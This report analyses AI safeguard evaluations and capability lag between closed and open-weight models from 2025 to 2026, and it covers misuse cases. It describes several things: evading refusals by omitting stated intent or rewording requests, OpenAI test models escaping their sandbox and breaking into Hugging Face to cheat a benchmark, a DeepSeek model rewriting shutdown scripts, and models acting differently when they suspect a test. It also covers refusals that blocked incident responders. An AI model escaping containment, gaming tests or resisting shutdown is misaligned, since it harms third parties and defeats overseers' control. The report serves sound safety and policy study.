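On these figures, DeepSeek's own service had about as much protection as o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more against jailbreaks, while the downloaded weights had very little. The same model gave unsafe answers to disguised requests 20 times as often without the risk control system. DeepSeek chose the questions, the grading instructions and the risk control system, so the system may work better on this test than on requests that outsiders write.

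The table also shows why refusal rates are a poor measure of safety. Claude and o1 had similar rates of unsafe answers to plain questions, but o1 refused half of them, while Claude refused fewer than 4 per cent. Claude mostly gave answers that the grader considered safe.

Hosted R1 and downloaded R1 therefore count as two providers with equally capable models, and even a perfect filter on DeepSeek's website would not have raised the safeguard floor. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that locally run copies lack such a filter, and advises developers who build services on open models to add one. A company serving customers has reason to follow this advice, but someone running a private copy in order to misuse it does not.

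Hardware limits kept some people from running the full model. Arrieta and colleagues had a server with 512 gigabytes of memory and a professional graphics card, but could run only the distilled version. Someone with similar equipment who wanted to misuse the model would also have had to use a weaker version, unless they rented machines. Zhou and colleagues found that the distilled version was less safe than its base, Meta's Llama model, on all four of their sets of harmful tasks. This suggests that DeepSeek's extra training had undone some of Meta's safety work.

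People who have a copy of R1 can also make it stricter. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) presents versions of R1 that researchers retrained to refuse more. When asked about ways of executing a person, a distilled R1 began listing historical and current methods, while the retrained version declined. Retraining may help a business that wants a cautious model, but people can still use the less strict original because its weights remain available.

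A host can hide R1's reasoning from users, but anyone running a copy can read it. Zhou and colleagues graded the reasoning separately and found it less safe than the final answer on every benchmark where they compared the two. In one example, R1 worked through ideas for breaking into the United Nations' computer networks before declining to help. In DeepSeek's own tests without the risk control system, R1's safety score on HarmBench was 35 per cent, rising to 58 per cent when the reasoning was hidden.

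### Why the figures disagree

Three HarmBench tests of R1 gave very different results. Marjanović and colleagues found 30 per cent of answers harmful, DeepSeek's safety score of 35 implies 65 per cent, and Cisco reported 100 per cent. Cisco used a program that kept looking for a way to disguise each request until one worked, while Marjanović and colleagues sent the requests unchanged. DeepSeek's figure includes requests for copyrighted material, which Marjanović and colleagues left out. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the low score largely to these requests, such as one for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Writing out the lyrics may infringe copyright, but it doesn't show whether strangers can get R1's help with a weapon.

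The results also depend on the grader. DeepSeek's researchers found a relatively small grading model unreliable on HarmBench and replaced it with GPT-4o. In the test by Arrieta and colleagues, GPT-3.5 labelled 161 of R1's answers unsafe, and the researchers agreed with 148 of those labels. For o3-mini, they agreed with only 13 of 20. Relying on GPT-3.5 alone would therefore have exaggerated o3-mini's failures proportionally more than R1's. The researchers did not recheck the answers GPT-3.5 labelled safe, so they may have missed unsafe answers from both models. People also disagree, and Arrieta and colleagues note that Europeans may judge civilian gun use more harshly than others do.

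The zero in China Unicom's test probably has more to do with the test's questions and definition of harm than with the use of Chinese. DeepSeek translated its own questions into 50 languages and scored the answers on a scale that gave partial credit for refusals. R1 without risk control scored 74.2 per cent overall, close to GPT-4o's 75.2, and at least 60 in every language.

Even the order of the models changes from test to test. R1 gave harmful answers more often than V3 in the HarmBench study but refused more often than V3 in the Chinese study. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, R1 was safer than V3 on general policies and less safe on cyberattacks. No one could use these results to name one provider as the least restrictive for every task.

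### What a compliance rate leaves out

A count of unsafe answers gives each one the same weight, however harmful it is. One of the unsafe answers that Arrieta and colleagues print describes how Meta allegedly tracks children online without their parents' consent. That answer would hardly help anyone commit a crime, but it counts as much as working instructions for an attack would.

None of the teams reported testing whether R1's instructions would work in practice. Zhou and colleagues came closest to measuring usefulness. They took questions that both R1 and V3 had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two models trained to predict how helpful people would find them. R1's answers scored higher, and the researchers noted that reasoning models usually gave more detail and structure. In the phishing conversations, an automatic grader rated R1's skill at manipulation at 2.89 out of 5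 and V3's at 2.17. These measurements support the worry that a more capable model does more damage each time it fails to refuse. But a recipe can look detailed and helpful and still be wrong, and novices, who need the most help, are also the least able to spot the mistake.

Compliance rates also don't account for repeated attempts. Suppose a model answers a particular harmful request one time in 20. A test that uses the request once will usually record a refusal, but a user who sends it 30 times has a 79 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Cisco set its target models to vary their output as little as possible, which made the test repeatable but excluded this effect of chance.

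The rates also don't show R1's marginal risk, because none of these tests compared people using R1 with people using search engines, textbooks and earlier models. They don't measure R1's capabilities either, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined along with safeguards when it evaluated DeepSeek's models later in 2025.

### Amodei's claim about biological weapons

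In a February 2025 interview with *ChinaTalk* (Schneider, 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information.

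Amodei didn't say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, though the interview took place soon after R1's release and was largely about it. He gave no figures, and no data was published with the claim, so outsiders could not check how many questions Anthropic had asked or how rare the information was. He also had an interest in the matter because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and in the same interview he argued for tighter limits on selling chips to China. The nearest published figure is the 13 harmful answers out of 28 in the HarmBench study, but that category includes drugs, and the grader did not check whether the information was hard to find.

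Amodei told Schneider that he did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next. A researcher who had led such tests at OpenAI wrote in Lawfare that testing teams had found earlier leading models not capable enough for extreme harms, but that nobody could count on that any longer. If Amodei and the researcher were right, R1's answers did little to help anyone build a biological weapon in early 2025. But its release showed that a developer could release a model close to the frontier without effective refusals on this subject, and a later model released in the same way could be capable enough to help someone build one.

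Anthropic said more broadly, in written answers that U.S. Congress (2025) published after a June hearing, that Chinese models like DeepSeek's often lack "basic safeguards". DeepSeek's own figures support that description much more for the downloaded weights, which gave unsafe answers to 86 per cent of disguised requests, than for the company's website.

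## Assessments that measure capability and safeguards together

How often a model complies matters to the argument about the least restrictive developer only if the model can do what it agrees to do. Since September 2025, government institutes and outside testers have published assessments of what Chinese open-weight models can do, what they refuse, or both. Most of this work concerns hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. Much less of it covers biology, although the case for refusals depends most on biology.

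### DeepSeek's models in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI reported on DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1. It ran the three models from downloaded weights and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, but it still answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

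CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". The US government has an interest in reaching that conclusion about a rival's industry. The 94 per cent figure is still credible, because it is close to what DeepSeek itself found for R1 without the risk control system.

How useful those answers were depended on the subject. In December 2025, CAISI published scores for the same models while assessing Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

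| Test | R1-0528 | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking problems) | 35.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| CVE-Bench (known software flaws) | 36.0 | 50.5 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 81.3 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |

R1-0528 solved about half as many hacking problems as GPT-5, so a hacker who switched to it after a refusal got much weaker help. On the science questions in GPQA, it did slightly better than Anthropic's Opus 4. Refusals by American developers in late 2025 therefore restricted access to hacking skill more than access to scientific knowledge. However, GPQA covers ordinary biology, chemistry and physics, and a good score doesn't mean that a model can help with a weapon.

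OpenAI's gpt-oss, also an open-weight model, did better than R1-0528 on both hacking tests, so the least restrictive option for some hacking tasks in 2025 may have been an American model with its refusals removed. Kimi K2 Thinking is harder to rank because CAISI tested it for political censorship but published no results on harmful requests.

### Putting a date on the gap

CAISI later began to express gaps in capability as months of delay. Its method comes from the statistics of school exams, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model i has an ability θ_i, each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model solves the task is

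p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. It puts ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model's lag is roughly the time since the leading American models were at the same level.

CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

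DeepSeek's own results, on benchmarks it picked, put V4 Pro level with models only two months old. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of the nine were not public, so developers could not easily have trained on them.

The lag varies widely between subjects, which a single number can't show. V4 Pro solved 74 per cent of the difficult science problems in FrontierScience, and Anthropic's two-month-old Opus 4.6 solved 72 per cent. On a set of hacking challenges, V4 Pro's estimated score was 32 per cent, against 46 for Opus 4.6 and 71 for GPT-5.5. Someone using V4 Pro instead of Opus 4.6 would therefore have lost almost nothing in scientific explanations but a lot in help with hacking.

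In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the lag for hacking alone. Its testers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technical non-expert could do to ones that require ten years' experience. They also tested how far the models could carry an attack in simulated company networks.

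On the short tasks, V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier at every level of difficulty. In the main simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it tested the models on fewer networks than short tasks.

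Refusals barely hindered the testers. V4 Pro sometimes declined a short task, usually one that involved reverse engineering a program, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

### Refusals that depend on the wording

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most informative of these studies for this argument because it reports detailed results for both capability and safeguards. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it. It was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Stronger closed models already existed, as the table of scores (in per cent) shows.

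| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit (code that turns the flaw into an attack) it can. The model earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code.

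CAISI tested in two ways whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help with hacking. First, CAISI wrote 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most of them under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building an attack but state no bad intention.

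A misuser can get around these refusals by leaving out the purpose. That takes no technical skill and hardly any time, so we learn little from the 30 refusals about the safeguard floor for someone who knows how to ask. They may still stop casual users. A stricter rule would hinder defenders, who build exploits to find out which flaws are serious.

The nonprofit SaferAI recorded fewer refusals from GLM-5.2 than CAISI did. According to The Next Web, the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. The difference from CAISI's results on its 30 requests is again most likely due to wording, because a dual-use task need not mention any harm.

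CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as the American models on general science, which suggests that many were, but helping someone through laboratory work takes more than knowing facts.

In all these comparisons, CAISI measured the American models' capabilities with their system-level safeguards off, and their refusals with those safeguards on. Turning the safeguards off for the capability tests was sensible, because filters would have blocked some of the hacking tasks and made a capable model look weak. But the public can't use the unfiltered models, so the scores overstate how much more an American model would help a misuser. For some offensive tasks, a weaker model that doesn't refuse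 may already be more useful.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights with no extra filters, as a private user would, and did not test Z.AI's own website. It kept the model's trained refusals in place, so its results are a lower bound on what a misuser could get. Someone who removed the refusals would not need a jailbreak or careful wording.

### How far a willing model gets

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has ineffective safeguards but is not capable enough for the hardest work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards did not prevent the model from trying to build exploits or carry out attacks. UK AISI and CAISI tested it shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights.

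On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. CAISI's own assessment had given GLM-5.2 about 21, so a difference of a few points means little. Yet Kimi K3 did not manage to run its own code, the stage that lets an attacker take over the target, on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest models did so on an average of 20. If the flaws were a random sample, Kimi K3's true success rate would be unlikely to exceed about 7 per cent.

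This result shows why an average lag can mislead. Kimi K3 earned about a third of the available points, all from the earlier stages. A model that reliably crashes a browser is not enough for an attacker who needs to take it over. In July 2026, refusals by the developers of the strongest models therefore still protected against this attack, no matter how readily Kimi K3 complied with requests.

The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The American models' system-level safeguards were again off.

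Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. An attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. The attempts can also be inexpensive. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run in the same network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, at the developer's advertised prices, and about $85 with Opus 4.6.

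Real networks are harder to attack, though. The simulation had no defenders or defensive software, and the model could fail repeatedly and set off alarms without penalty. The simulation was also built with a route to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody gives it a way in. That might describe a local business with poor security, but probably not a bank.

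### GLM-5.3 closes much of the gap

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In early December it was still the newest model among the assessments listed on the website of NIST, CAISI's parent standards institute. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, an August Axios report, describes how Z.AI trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but scored below both on ExploitBench.

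Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The security research firm Irregular had tested the older GLM-5.2 on multi-stage attacks in July. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model often scouted the target or broke in at one point but never completed an attack.

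In Irregular's later study, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It did not refuse any of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. The two results are only roughly comparable, but the gap between the models still appears to be large for long attacks.

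The gap was much smaller for single flaws. AsiaOne also reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Someone who wanted to misuse Mythos but could not get access to it could download a model that was nearly as good at this kind of task.

Anthropic's researchers also examined GLM-5.3's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and keeps its own weights private, so it stands to gain if governments and customers come to see open-weight models as dangerous. However, Irregular's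 finding of no refusals supports the claim that the safeguards are weak, and the Japanese result supports the claim about capability.

GLM-5.3's scores may somewhat exaggerate its ability. In separate tests, Irregular found that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, and reached correct answers that way. If it did something similar with published software flaws, a benchmark would overstate how well it could attack a flaw nobody had written about. The multi-stage attacks are probably a better guide, since completing them takes planning as well as memory.

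Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag also differ. NIST put it at around four months, according to AsiaOne. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, uses a different index of hacking ability and finds a longer gap.

| Model | Tester | What the tester measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
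| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | All subjects | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | NIST | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The testers have different interests. The US government would like to show a long American lead, while Anthropic's warnings are more persuasive if the lead is short. NIST reported one of the shortest gaps for GLM-5.3, which makes it less likely that the American lead was deliberately exaggerated. All the 2026 estimates for hacking put the lag between four and seven months, depending mostly on whether the task is short or long.

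### A safer model from DeepSeek

DeepSeek updated V4 Pro in August 2026 and commissioned Concordia AI, the Chinese safety organisation, to test the new version, called V4 Pro 0813. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation of people, and loss of human control. It compares the model with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

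V4 Pro 0813 was much safer than its predecessor, and its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas. In hacking, it could help people find and exploit flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks, and Concordia AI thinks it may make certain dual-use work easier, such as working out why a lab procedure failed.

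When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Adding guardrails around it raised its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. As with R1, the scores without guardrails determine the safeguard floor.

DeepSeek paid for the study, which is a reason for caution. Concordia AI says the two agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the results, and that DeepSeek couldn't review or block them. The published findings include some unfavourable to DeepSeek, such as the model rewriting shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of the relevant tests run without guardrails. Concordia AI also had a less obvious tie to another developer. It had written its framework for open-weight models with Z.AI, whose GLM-5.3 was in the comparison.

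Work by other groups partly supports these findings. Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas. In October, the Beijing group Fangcun AI tested V4.1 Flash, a newer and smaller DeepSeek model, without DeepSeek's funding. Fangcun also found improvements over earlier V4 models, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), but it studied whether the model oversteps its instructions and evades oversight, not whether it refuses to help criminals.

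Both groups noticed that DeepSeek's models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this most on benchmarks about blackmail-like behaviour and resisting shutdown, so it casts less doubt on the jailbreak results. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it would look safer than it is, and the real floor would be lower than the measured one.

Under the minimum formula, DeepSeek's improvement did little to raise the floor. Misusers can still download the April version and use it for anything it can do. For harder hacking tasks, they can use GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, which are more capable than V4 Pro 0813. The improvement does protect the ordinary customers of companies that use DeepSeek's newest model.

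### Where the floor binds and for how long

On the evidence up to early December 2026, the least restrictive developer determines how much help people can get from AI for some kinds of misuse but not for others. Where it does, stricter refusals by other developers add little.

| Task | Is a downloadable model good enough? | How readily does it help? | Do refusals by strict developers still matter? |
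|---|---|---|---|
| Answering science questions | Yes, or very nearly | Readily, at least after a jailbreak | Little |
| Attacking a single known software flaw | Often, with GLM-5.3 | Readily | Little, except for flaws that only newer models can exploit |
| Attacking a small, undefended network | Sometimes, with Kimi K3 | Readily | Somewhat, because the best closed models are more reliable |
| Long attacks in many stages | Seldom | Readily | Yes, for some months |
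| Laboratory work on a pathogen | Unknown | More readily than American models | Probably |

By mid-2026, then, safeguards were almost no obstacle to using AI for hacking, and the public was protected mainly because the models that would help weren't good enough at it. That protection weakens with each better open-weight release. GLM-5.2 completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks in July, and GLM-5.3 completed three in October's results.

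The measured lag is a rough estimate of how long a strict developer's refusals keep an ability out of reach. If a closed model gains a new hacking skill in December 2026, an open-weight model should have it between April and July 2027. UK AISI warned against treating its figures as a forecast, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps it had seen and open-weight models might not follow as quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at attacking single flaws about four months later, at the short end of the range.

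Four months can be useful. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first, and Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. The figure is Anthropic's own, and a weakness still has to be fixed after it is found. The benefit came from restricting who could use the model, but refusals that hold up against jailbreaks would give defenders the same kind of time when a model is on general sale.

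The lag is an imperfect measure of this time because it starts when a closed model is released. Even if Chinese developers keep the same pace, the lag shrinks when American companies hold a finished model back for more safety tests and grows when they release it sooner. Neither choice changes the date when a misuser can download a model with the same abilities.

Closed models keep gaining new capabilities, so at any given time some tasks are possible only with the strict developers' models. As long as downloadable models lag behind, those developers' refusals can still help prevent misuse of the newest and hardest capabilities. How much this helps depends on how much more harmful those tasks are than the ones misusers can already do with a downloaded model, and on whether defenders use the months they gain.

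None of these figures can safely be applied to biology. UK AISI says this of its own results, which cover only hacking. CAISI measured how often and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered biological questions, but did not check the answers. Scores in general science suggest a shorter lag than in hacking, perhaps almost none. These scores do not show uplift, which is how much more successful a novice in a laboratory would be with a model than without one. To measure uplift, researchers would have to watch people attempt the work under both conditions. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluations of this kind.

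## What people do when a model refuses

According to the argument, people will go elsewhere when a model refuses them. Nobody has measured how many do, and the 70 per cent in the earlier example was invented. The evidence from real use is one well-documented switch, made by a defender, and dozens of misuse cases that AI companies have published about their own users.

### The Hugging Face break-in

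In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The company had reduced their refusals on hacking and left off the filters that protect its products, to measure the most the models could do. The models had no direct internet access, but they found an unknown flaw in supporting software and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions, and broke into its systems to cheat on the test.

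*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the platform's own timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The models reached no customer content except five datasets, which were apparently connected with the benchmark.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with AI tools, then had to reconstruct what the intruder had done. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) says staff first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The staff then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events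 in hours, a job that would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

The switch was easy. GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier, was free to download and good enough for the job. But Hugging Face already had the hardware and expertise because hosting open models is its business. It advises other defenders to choose and vet a model before an incident, presumably because a less prepared company would struggle to do so during one. Most misusers are under less time pressure than a company under attack, so they can take longer to switch.

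The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence of how attackers respond to refusals. The attacker was an American company's own system with its refusals turned down for a test, and nobody had switched to a permissive provider to carry out the attack. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it, and supposed that it was either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The evidence that attackers have permissive alternatives comes instead from tests of models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

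### What refusals cost defenders

Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, adds that a provider may flag a defender's account during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, and he has long opposed restricting them.

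David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, drew the broadest conclusion, arguing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. That follows only if the strong claim is true and the limits stop hardly any misuse. Hugging Face, which the limits had actually hindered, was more cautious and wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

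Government pressure may have made the problem worse. In June the Trump administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that a jailbreak got past Fable's safeguards on hacking. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the security researcher Katie Moussouris said that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Fable 5 returned in early July with what Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* calls "an improved safety classifier", and Hugging Face ran into refusals within about two weeks. The new classifier can't be the whole explanation, because Opus refused as well. Still, the government had pressed an already strict developer to become stricter, and that pressure didn't affect GLM-5.2.

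Other security specialists made the same complaint. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models slow incident response while attackers face no such limits. The programmer Simon Willison called the break-in the strongest case yet that uneven access to models makes software harder to secure.

One remedy is vetted access, which helps people who apply before they need it and whose work the provider counts as defence. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme only after the break-in. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study offensive capabilities find special access much harder to get than those who study defence. An open-weight model may be the only practical option for academics who study offensive capabilities.

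### Misusers who combined models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the closest thing to a documented case of a misuser switching models after a refusal. A person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on such operations, and these reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider programme had at least hundreds of staff and used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

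The campaign evidently went ahead despite the refusal, as the strong claim would predict. It is less clear that another model replaced ChatGPT, since an organisation of that size could have planned the campaign without AI. The user's later visits count against the strong claim, because OpenAI, the strict provider, learned about the whole programme from reports the user brought to ChatGPT for editing, and then exposed the campaign.

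More often, actors used different models for different parts of a project. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine an automated phishing system that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. Anthropic banned a China-based defence researcher who was using Claude to build targeting software for electronic warfare and had connected it to a self-hosted model.

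In another of Anthropic's cases, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards, and the finished version ran on local models. When Anthropic banned the consultant, the design work with Claude ended but the platform kept running. A refusal at the start might have achieved more, because the consultant relied on Claude for most of the engineering.

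These cases contradict the strong claim's assumption that combining models brings no advantage. People who already had a permissive model still used a strict one for the parts where it was better.

Some criminals stole access to Claude even though they could have downloaded another model for free. One French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen access keys. A Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying and failing to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. One group sold cheap "Claude" access that secretly connected buyers to a different model.

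If the free models had been just as good for these people, they would have had less reason to steal. But Anthropic points out that a stolen key also provides free computing power and hides the thief behind the key's owner, so some of them may not have cared much which model they got. The cases end in August 2026, the month GLM-5.3 came out, and thieves may value Claude less now that a free model is almost as good at some kinds of attack.

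### Misusers who stayed and asked again

The argument treats a refusal as the moment when a user leaves. In several of Anthropic's cases the user stayed and rephrased the request.

| Who | What Claude refused | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian developer of malware and phishing pages | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Kept using Claude and got help with much of the work |
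| User linked to a Chinese police academy | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Asked again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets |
| Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Several requests, including work on a document that Claude identified as political defamation | Negotiated milder wording and went on building the platform |
| Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants, so that security forces would act against them | Attributed the claims to anonymous sources |

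Anthropic eventually banned all four. In the first three cases, the refusals did little more than slow the user down. In the fourth, Claude at least did not help put named people in danger.

For these users, rewording a request was evidently easier than changing provider. In the minimum formula, their easiest route was therefore through the strict developer itself. More consistent refusals by Anthropic would have made their work harder, at least until switching to another model became easier. The assumption in both claims that another developer has the weakest safeguards leaves out this possibility.

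OpenAI had a similar case in 2025, when Russian-speaking criminals tried to develop malware with ChatGPT. IT Brew (2025) reports that the models refused the clearly malicious requests and that the company disrupted the operation. OpenAI (2025) found no evidence that its models had given any of the actors in its report new offensive capabilities. The company was assessing its own product, but its finding fits the wider pattern of that year, in which actors mostly used AI to speed up what they already did.

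Someone who moves from one strict, monitored provider to another can still risk detection, because the two companies may be able to combine what they know. Anthropic found a political influence operation in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to its platform after earlier misuse. In the 2025 Axios report, OpenAI confirmed that an actor it had disrupted was the same one Anthropic had flagged.

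But losing an account is a mild punishment. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news, and Anthropic expects the people behind that operation to try again. A group in Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets had already built simulation tools that worked offline, so Anthropic's ban cut off its access to Claude but not to those tools.

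### How close the alternatives are

Permissive models are easy to find. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. According to a Mozilla count that Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models there in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

Many customers choose these models because they cost less than American ones, so their popularity doesn't imply misuse. The ranking also counts tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, so a few companies with heavy workloads can outweigh thousands of occasional users. But the count does show that a very large amount of ordinary work already runs on open-weight models, so a misuser needs no special knowledge to come across one.

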